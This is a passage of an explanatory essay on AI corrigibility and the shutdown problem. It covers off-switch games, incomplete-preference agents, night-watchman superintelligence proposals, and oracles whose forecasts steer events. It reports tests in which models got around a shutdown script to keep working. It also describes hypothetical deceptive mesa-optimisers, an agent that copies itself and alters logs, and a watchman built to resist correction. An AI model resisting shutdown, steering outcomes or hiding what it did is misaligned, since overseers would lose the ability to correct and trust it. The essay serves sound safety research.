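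More generally, if the action is good with probability *p*, which is at least one half, deferring beats acting only while the human's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only if the human errs less than 1% of the time, so the incentive to defer weakens as the robot gets better at predicting what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a superintelligence might have as little reason to defer to most adults as the car has to defer to the toddler.

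Higher stakes can restore the incentive to defer. If the robot estimates a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500, acting has an expected value of 4.9, and deferring is better as long as the human errs less than about a third of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, in which Thorstad criticises several shutdown theorems, relies on similar reasoning. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, so it should make an agent that cares about people more willing to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. However, the off switch is there mainly in case the agent doesn't care about what people want, and in that case this argument offers no reassurance.

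Programmers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its user wants can't choose anything useful to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unnecessary uncertainty reduced the robot's value, and that the loss was larger when the robot had more possible actions. They also assumed that the robot could learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the robot easier to predict, but it will still overrule people for some values of those statistics.

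Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't make an agent accept correction either. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would let people tell it the answer, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Correction as the only goal

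Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the earlier work went wrong by combining corrigibility with another goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to stay switched on, which competes with its willingness to stop. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training large general-purpose models to have only one goal, keeping a designated person or group (the principal) able to understand, guide and correct them.

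If the principal asked such an agent to maximise a company's profits, the agent would first ask about the timeframe, the permitted methods and the possible harm to others. It would pause for advice before doing anything irreversible, and the principal could withdraw any instruction it had given. Potham and Harms regard such an agent as close to a tool because it would have no independent plans for the world.

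They also hope the goal will reinforce itself. An agent that is slightly less corrigible than intended should still let people fix it, whereas an agent with slightly wrong values would defend them. Harms has since become less confident about this. A small improvement in an agent's behaviour might require a completely different design, and the visible signs of a flaw could disappear long before the flaw does.

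Harms also found a serious error in his own mathematics. He had defined a person's power as the gap between how well things go when they act on their own values and how well things go when they act on other, randomly chosen values. An agent can widen that gap by making the second case worse. Harms realised that an agent maximising this quantity could be rewarded for ruining the world in the ordinary situation where people's actions match their values. None of the researchers who had read the proposal seemed to have noticed, and he now recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. The idea may survive without the formula, but nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to trust.

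Even a perfect version would do what its principal wanted. In one of Potham and Harms's draft training examples, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms mark the refusal as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. They want certification for principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the agent, because building them in would give it a second goal again. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called his agenda "extremely dangerous" and argued that slowing AI research would be much wiser, if people can manage it.

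### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants a safeguard that works even if an agent's goals are bad. He first explains why indifference to shutdown is fragile. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one. If its preferences are complete, as most of decision theory assumes, any small improvement to the long life will make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

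A small bonus is less likely to settle a choice when preferences are incomplete. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the orchestra offers another £100 a year. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. When an agent has to choose between lengths, it chooses at random. He proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, stop an agent from sacrificing anything to change when it is shut down. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would make as many as it could in whatever time it had, but would not give up a single paperclip to get more time.

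Philosophers have long known that someone with incomplete preferences can accept a series of trades and end up paying for something they could have had for free. An intelligent agent might notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tested the idea on four fairly small language models. During training, a model repeatedly chose between tasks that ended at different times, and its reward shrank if it kept choosing the same shutdown time. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so the best strategy was to choose at random between shutdown times and then do the best available work.

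The researchers then gave the models a different kind of problem. In one example, a model had to summarise a legal case. It had a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when its work would score 9. It could spend time writing a script that raised the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether the shutdown comes early or late, so an agent of Thornley's kind would not write it. In October 2026 the researchers replaced their earlier results, which were partly due to the order of the options, with new ones from bigger models. The percentages below are the shares of answers in which a model accepted lower scores to influence its shutdown.

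| Model | Ordinary training | Thornley-style training | Ordinary, small gain | Thornley-style, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved all four models in the right direction, and they still almost always chose the better work for a given shutdown time. The effect was larger where influencing the shutdown gained the model little. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to influence its shutdown in at least about two thirds of its answers. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from controlling computers that people might want to turn off.

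An agent of this kind may also be less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a small grid where an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's agent presses it half the time, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand more coins. This would matter less in a workplace where managers decide how long a job lasts.

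*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, because it plans for each possible lifetime without considering how likely that lifetime is. Thornley's preferences also don't guarantee that an agent won't build helpers that keep running after it stops. The researchers who ran the tests reply that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

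### Newer proofs and what they assume

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes modifying a goal so that the agent acts as though it could refuse a shutdown request without losing anything, yet accepts the request if it receives one. The agent then has nothing to gain by preventing the request. This meets four of the five conditions from 2015, and an extension covers any agents it builds. But an agent that plans as though it could always refuse may not prepare to be shut down. If it were operating a crane, for example, it might leave a load hanging unless the original goal included a reason not to.

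*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. It also covers agents that create other agents over a longer period. If the agent learns each part of its value system with an error of at most *ε*, and its plans are within *ε* of the best, the probability that it breaks any safety condition stays below a calculable limit. The usefulness of this limit depends on measuring *ε* for a real system, in situations that its developers may never have tested. The proof also assumes reasonably vigilant humans.

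*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an AI helping a person whose preferences it has to learn. Each choice covers what the AI does and whether it shuts down, and the person sends a signal about both. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can outweigh another, so an agent could put obeying a shutdown command above any quantity of finished work. The model also requires preferences about the task to be independent of preferences about shutdown, which is a strong requirement because most people would want a surgical robot to finish closing the wound before it turned itself off.

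These results show that parts of the 2015 problem have solutions if the agent has the right structure, but not that training a large neural network produces that structure.

### What current models do, and what companies ask

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance that Thorstad discusses. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (all from 2025), got around the script and continued working in 88% to 95% of runs.

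The models had been told to finish the problems, so their resistance may have been persistence more than self-preservation. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% when they told it to put shutdown above everything else.

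Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that most of the remaining problem lies with one unusually risky model, and that nothing in the test resembled a catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of strong claims about extinction. But the results also show that these models did not treat shutdown as overriding their other instructions unless somebody said so very clearly. A company can't count on such careful wording when an agent has worked alone for weeks and nobody foresaw the emergency.

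Companies now write this kind of priority into their rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance for models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. The guidance leaves room for judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, but it also combines several goals in one system, which Harms considers a mistake.

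Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models sets a stricter ranking, with human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules, as the models in the mathematics test had done. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but only tests can show whether the models behave that way.

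### From the AI Nanny to the night watchman

Even a perfectly corrigible agent does nothing about a rival's dangerous agent unless its principal orders it to. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more direct solution in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His AI Nanny would be moderately more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control many robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, giving people time to decide what to do about still more powerful AI.

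Under Goertzel's limits, the Nanny would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But he also wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would give it a much larger role than a guard's.

In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, proposed a narrower job for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a government protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman would apply this to relations between countries. He imagines that the United States and China are racing toward superintelligence, the risk of war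 is growing, and researchers have basically worked out how to make AI trustworthy. The countries could then agree to build one system to keep the peace.

The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would need to watch the world closely enough to detect such threats, with as little intrusion as possible.

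The watchman's most important power would be over other superintelligences. It would stop training runs that might produce a dangerous rival, or audit the resulting system and perhaps oversee its training. Countries would still want better AI, so Neyman wants the watchman to keep improving itself so that it can safely allow other systems to become more capable. It might pay for this by taking part in the world economy. Goertzel's Nanny, by contrast, was supposed to improve only slowly.

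Neyman also gives the watchman duties beyond preventing violence. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, because today's governments can't speak for future people and don't know what they would be giving away. It would prevent governments from using AI to make authoritarian rule permanent, and it would block extortion in international negotiations. One commenter thought these additions would make the plan unacceptable to the governments that had to agree to it.

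The watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed procedures agreed on before it was built. Neyman suggests that amending or retiring the watchman should require a consensus of the major powers. The rules shouldn't name the United States or China, since either might be unimportant in a century. A panel of people, perhaps with AI assistance, could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could predict what such a panel would decide.

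### Taiwan, oppressive states, and who watches the watchman

A rule against invasion requires someone to decide which borders count. One commenter asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman had anticipated part of the problem. He would prefer a watchman that prevented an invasion, but he thinks China might not agree without an explicit exception for Taiwan. He compares this with the compromises in the US Constitution, including the one over the slave trade, which the states accepted because they valued a union more than any particular term. But such bargains can harm people who had no part in negotiating them, as the compromise over the slave trade harmed enslaved people. People in Taiwan could be in a similar position, with a superintelligence enforcing the deal.

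The same commenter asked who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its own citizens, or if a persecuted region tried to secede. Genocide is on Neyman's list of catastrophes, and his watchman would also oppose AI-enforced authoritarianism that threatened to become permanent. Much repression falls short of either, and the proposal mostly leaves it to national governments. A neighbour that sent troops to help would be invading, so the watchman could end up protecting a cruel government from the outside pressure that might have removed it.

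Another commenter raised a related problem about bargaining. Countries negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If the watchman removes that option, something else will determine who gets what when talks fail. Existing property rights might be enough on Earth, but nobody has established rights to most of space. The watchman's designers would then have to settle questions that Neyman hopes to leave to a wiser future society.

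One objection was "who night-watches the night-watchman?" A world body with a monopoly on violence, control over AI training and broad surveillance would be close to a global dictatorship if its goals were wrong or someone corrupted it. Neyman would let the major powers inspect the watchman's training to confirm that nobody had inserted a hidden loyalty. He also suggests having one system decide on an action, a second check that the action is within the watchman's authority, and a third carry it out. Alternatively, an American watchman and a Chinese one could oversee different regions, though he leaves open what happens when they disagree about Taiwan.

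Separate systems help only if their failures are independent, and all three could share the same mistake if developers trained them in the same way. One commenter argued that training a model for a narrow purpose tends to give it many other values too, so a watchman would probably not be politically neutral. Neyman's proposal assumes that researchers have largely solved alignment. It depends on this more than most proposals do, because the watchman is built to resist anyone who tries to fix it alone.

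### Who holds the switch

A corrigible agent obeys whoever holds its switch. If that person is careful and decent, people can correct the agent's mistakes and change their minds about what they want from it. If a dictator or a small group of executives holds the switch, its obedience helps them take over. The night watchman binds everyone, including the people who built it. It could prevent a takeover that a corrigible agent would carry out, but an error in its goals would be much harder to reverse.

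The difference narrows once the watchman has an amendment procedure, because a group can then correct it. The number of members who must agree matters a lot. Suppose five powers decide independently, and each has a 0.9 probability of approving a correction the watchman needs and a 0.3 probability of approving a harmful change that benefits its sponsors.

| Approval required | Needed correction passes | Harmful change passes |
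|---|---|---|
| One designated power | 90% | 30% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 16% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% |

In this example, the consensus that Neyman favours almost eliminates abuse but leaves a real fault in place about four times in ten. A majority repairs nearly every fault but lets through roughly one harmful change in six. The powers would not really decide independently. If the watchman advised them, a single persuasive argument could win over all five, so the watchman would also need to meet the 2015 requirement not to manipulate the people who can correct it.

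If the company running its research agent for thirty days had made the agent corrigible, it would stop when the managers told it to, and so would any copies if the fourth condition held. But someone would have to notice the problem and want the work to stop. An agent that paused for advice before every irreversible step, as Potham and Harms recommend, would not run unattended for long. A night watchman could block the run against the managers' wishes, or search for escaped copies at machine speed in countries where no regulator has authority. To do that, it would need to see into every company and large data centre, and the managers could not overrule it if it mistook safe research for a threat.

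## How a system that only predicts can still steer events

A predictor only outputs probabilities for statements about the world, so it can't overrule a company's managers or chase escaped copies of an agent. It can still influence events, because people act on forecasts and their actions may change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

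Any useful forecast or oracle has some influence on events. The narrower danger for static designs is that training might reward a predictor for choosing forecasts based on their effects, which would give it something like a goal in the world.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the standard reply to papers that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon published in 1954. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is still accurate after publication if

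*f*(*p*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a value of *p* that meets this condition a fixed point. There is at least one if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump. *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of *f* must meet the line where the chance equals the forecast at some forecast from 0 to 1.

When people react abruptly to a forecast, there can be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that remains correct after they react. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe policymakers who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because any number above one half prevents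 the wave and any other number allows it. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each decision, stating that the wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

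### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose an AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. A forecast of 10% reassures depositors, and the chance is then 10%. A forecast of 99% sends them to withdraw their money, and the chance is then 99%. Both forecasts are fixed points, so the AI would be accurate whichever one it published.

Log loss is a common way to score forecasts, and developers also use it to train language models. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. At a fixed point *p*, the expected loss is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is about 0.325 for the 10% forecast and 0.056 for the 99% forecast. If the developers reward the AI for accuracy after publication, they push it toward causing the run, even if it isn't hostile to the bank, because it scores better when events are easier to predict.

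The AI's incentive depends on how certain each outcome is. If a panic made the run only 90% likely, the two losses would be equal and the AI would gain nothing by causing it. If reassurance made a run almost impossible, the AI would get its lowest loss by calming people down. But a predictable world isn't necessarily a good one. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

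The forecast with the best score may not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is accurate, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 75%. But a forecast of 83% raises the chance to about 77% and scores slightly better on average, with a squared error of 0.183 instead of 0.188. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

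*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, but they penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even the two-outcome rules leave the forecaster preferring either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so they would make the bank forecast accurate without making the AI indifferent to the run.

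### Where a reward for steering comes from

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, learning and steering. When a company replaces its forecasting model, the new model's error after release equals its error on today's data plus any change in error caused by its own effect on the world. Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second.

Training on a fixed set of past records rewards only learning, because no forecast can change those records. Scoring a model on later events can also reward steering. A company might try a hundred predictors for a year, keep the most accurate, and end up with one whose forecasts caused bank runs, even though training never rewarded that. Hudson lists this kind of selection as one possible source of steering, and another is a model that has learned only from history but recognises, once people use it, that it can influence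 the outcome. Bengio (2025), in a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that designers have to rule out anticipated feedback as well as actual feedback, since a predictor could work out during training how biased answers would reduce its future errors.

Many companies retrain their models on fresh data that the models' earlier forecasts have influenced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if people don't react too strongly to the forecasts and the loss is well behaved. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this result to strong reactions, as long as outcomes also depend a little on something the model doesn't influence and developers adjust the training suitably.

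Retraining of this kind doesn't reward steering, because each round treats the latest data as given, but it can still end badly. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the first forecast is below 60%, repeated retraining lowers it to 10%, and if it is above 60%, retraining raises it to 90%. Whether there is a run therefore depends on where the model happened to start, not on anyone's choice. Checking the forecasts against events wouldn't reveal this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be well calibrated after publication and still have the highest error possible for such a predictor, because it has led people to an outcome that is hard to predict.

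Steering occurs in systems that developers reward for it, such as the YouTube recommendations that Gwern describes. It is still a conjecture that a very capable predictor might steer events if it learned only from a fixed dataset.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an oracle that gains nothing from its influence. A few of its answers, chosen at random, are hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later scores them against what happened. For every other answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote.

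Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle receives a reward of *I* × *S*, where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't tell whether its answer will stay hidden, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads it. In the bank example, it would report how likely a run would be if the forecast stayed secret. A message that persuaded someone to release the oracle would earn it nothing, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of causes and rewards, in which nothing that happens in the actual world affects the oracle's score.

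They tested it on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For that company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the design doesn't reward the network for finding it.

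Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read an answer, they are no longer in the world it describes. That is a serious drawback for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn. It matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people hope a warning will prevent the event it predicts. Before the company starts its thirty-day research run, its managers need to know the chance that the agent copies itself if nobody steps in. If the oracle gives a 40% chance and they cancel the run, the forecast has been useful even though the agent never copied itself.

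But the oracle has an incentive to be accurate only if its designers sometimes hide its warning and let events happen without it. If the warning is about a dangerous agent, hiding it could let the agent escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model, so nobody has to withhold a real warning.

The original design has other drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The automatic system must also be able to score the answer, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users also cannot respond to a hidden answer by putting the same question to another oracle, because the first oracle could predict this, and its forecast would then include the effects of the second oracle's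 answer.

### Short answers, rival predictors and ranges

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case it can say only yes or no, which is too short to contain a persuasive argument. People read every answer, and the oracle can learn from all of them. Its reward must depend on one answer at a time, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many answers.

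Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. If nobody can check the halves separately, the oracles could together deliver a dangerous message that neither could send alone.

Limiting an oracle to short answers does not prevent the bank run, since a single "yes" may be enough to cause it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend such an oracle for questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. They also suggest ways to judge answers that are hard to check. For example, if the oracle recommends a research project, a funder could pay for that project and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

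Conditional forecasts create their own incentive to misreport, because only the forecast for the chosen option is tested. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker can choose between an option with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the predictor reports both honestly, the decision maker picks the better option and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.693. If it reports only a 20% chance for the better option, the decision maker picks the other one. That outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.562, and the false forecast is never exposed. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally can't prevent this kind of misreporting. They propose scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it brings about.

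Hudson would instead make two predictors compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus its rival's. A lie that made the outcome easier to predict would help both equally, so the gain would cancel. Hudson proves that the decision maker then learns which option is best, and that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this while treating all outcomes alike.

In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models with an ordinary accuracy objective learned to influence which action their user chose, and the user's results eventually stopped improving. With competing models, the results kept improving, and competition also reduced steering that a model had already learned. However, Hudson had built the incentive to steer into the ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show that steering arises by itself. The proof assumes that both predictors know the same facts, and it covers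 only what they can gain in score, so they could still cooperate if they shared some other goal.

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people and tries to remove its choice between possible answers. For example, a founder might ask how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number come true, an oracle that names one of them is choosing the startup's chance of success, which nobody asked it to do.

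Heitzig's oracle follows a rule that its designers set in advance. It starts with the chance of success if it declines to answer, say 40%. It then calculates what the chance would be if it announced 40%, what it would be if it announced that new number, and so on. In this example the numbers fall toward 10%, and the oracle reports a range of 10% to 40%, as long as announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing some number within it. Another version covers every self-fulfilling answer and reports 10% to 90%. The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but a founder won't learn much from a range that wide.

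### Goal-seeking processes inside a predictor

A careful scoring rule controls what training rewards, but not what the trained model computes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases in which a learned model is itself an optimiser. Suppose developers train a model to predict grandmasters' chess moves. One good method is to search for strong moves, so training could produce a model that searches for ways to win, even though its only task is prediction.

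That search is harmless as long as it serves the prediction. The worry is an inner process with its own goal. In deceptive alignment, such a process understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to that goal. It would predict accurately as long as doing so protected it from being changed, and it might later bias the few answers that mattered to its goal.

Average accuracy is a weak test of whether a predictor is steering events. If the correct estimate for some disaster is 60% and the predictor reports 1%, its expected log loss on that question rises by about 2.1, which adds only 0.000002 to the average over a million answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and it proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit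 depends on assumptions about how training behaves.

Bengio and colleagues also cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in current models, including models that detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Developers usually train such models on human ratings as well as text, though, and training on ratings rewards answers for their effect on people. The evidence makes hidden goals more plausible in agents and chatbots, but it doesn't show that training for prediction alone would produce them, and nobody has proved whether it would.

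### Predictions of a dangerous author

A predictor with no goals can still write what someone with bad goals would write. Researchers might try to get safety research from a predictive model by giving it the opening of a brilliant paper dated 2035 and asking it to write the rest. To continue the text, the model has to predict who wrote it. If a hostile superintelligence is a likely author, an accurate continuation could include subtle errors that such an author would plant, and this problem would get worse as the model became more accurate.

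*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that this risk rises whenever people ask the model for more, because they have to ask it to assume something less likely. Bayes' rule shows how quickly the risk can rise. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that a hostile AI wrote the text, and such an AI would produce work this good half the time. The chance of an AI author rises to about 2.5% if human researchers would produce such work one time in five, but to about 83% if they would do so one time in a thousand.

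A modest request may therefore be fairly safe even if asking the same model for a breakthrough would be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that asking the model to assume a good outcome can work much better than just hoping for one, provided the model puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists well below 50%.

The calculation follows from the assumptions, but nobody knows what probabilities a real model would use. Language models imitate people with goals, as Gwern noticed with GPT-3, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. It is conjecture that a model would also imitate a superintelligence, whose writing has never appeared in its training data. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid the problem by estimating whether a claim is true instead of predicting what someone would write about it.

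### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, but the footage shows only happy people. The problem is how to get the model to report the tampering.

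People could train a predictive system to answer questions using cases they have already judged. If their judgments are all correct, a model that gives the true answer and a model that gives whatever a person would believe will score the same, so training will not favour the truthful one. If some judgments are mistaken, the model that predicts beliefs will score better. The two models differ only where people are wrong, which is where people most need help. In a comic example on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, someone asks for a superintelligent insight and is told that all problems are the fault of the people they already dislike.

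In the thirty-day case, the agent might copy itself to another computer and then alter the logs. A predictor could correctly predict that the logs will look normal. But if asked whether a copy has left, it might answer no, because an engineer would conclude that from the logs. A guardrail that relied on this answer would let the run continue.

The equal scores follow from the set-up, but they don't show which kind of model would result from training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report as a collection of possible approaches to an open problem. Current models often flatter their users, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can harm vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs. Flattery is to be expected from a model that predicts approval, but it doesn't prove that the model has computed the correct answer and left it out. Bengio argues that a predictor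 could be safe without a full solution to this problem, if people can trust its confident answers and treat its uncertain ones as a reason not to act. He concedes that it might still contain information it doesn't report.

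## Place AI: a static world for people to explore, proposed in 2025

Place AI would be a store of simulated worlds that people enter and explore. It would take no actions and pursue no goals. A forum writer who posts as ank proposed it in 2025, most fully in *Effective Utopia & Startup Ways There*. If a predictor can compute something it never reports, people could try looking inside it instead of asking it questions, and Place AI takes this idea further than any other static design. In *How to make AI globally safe forever*, the Substack writer melonusk compares today's chatbots to a strict librarian who gives short answers and keeps the library closed, whereas Place AI would let everyone in.

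Place AI is an informal proposal that few people have discussed, and its author says that later additions left the text a bit disjointed in places. It is still useful to examine because it removes action from AI more completely than an oracle does, so it shows most clearly what a purely static superintelligence would leave undone.

### Worlds that people add and never delete

In ank's design, each moment of a simulated world is a fixed three-dimensional shape, like a paused video game. The system stores all the shapes, which together record a whole history. A visitor picks a moment and passes through the ones that follow it, which makes the world seem to move. ank compares this to a library of finished films, where a viewer chooses one and forgets the others while watching.

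People could add worlds, but nobody could delete one or change its past. Private matters would stay out of the record unless the people concerned chose to release them, perhaps 50 to 100 years after their deaths. Visitors could copy anything they liked into the physical world.

The first world would be a digital copy of Earth, which people would enter through an armchair with a brain-computer interface. In a shorter post, ank describes the first visitor getting hit by a car there and then opening their eyes at home, unharmed. Later worlds could have different laws of physics. Nobody would have to enter any of these worlds, and people could visit one together only if everyone agreed.

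Visitors could also choose to forget that they were in a simulation, and someone who has forgotten can't ask to leave. *Effective Utopia & Startup Ways There* therefore gives each visitor a guardian, a copy of the visitor who remembers everything and checks whether the next moment is bearable. People could also make independent copies of themselves. These copies would be people in ank's terms, but they would also be minds that run on computers and can multiply almost instantly, which is one of the things ank fears about AI agents.

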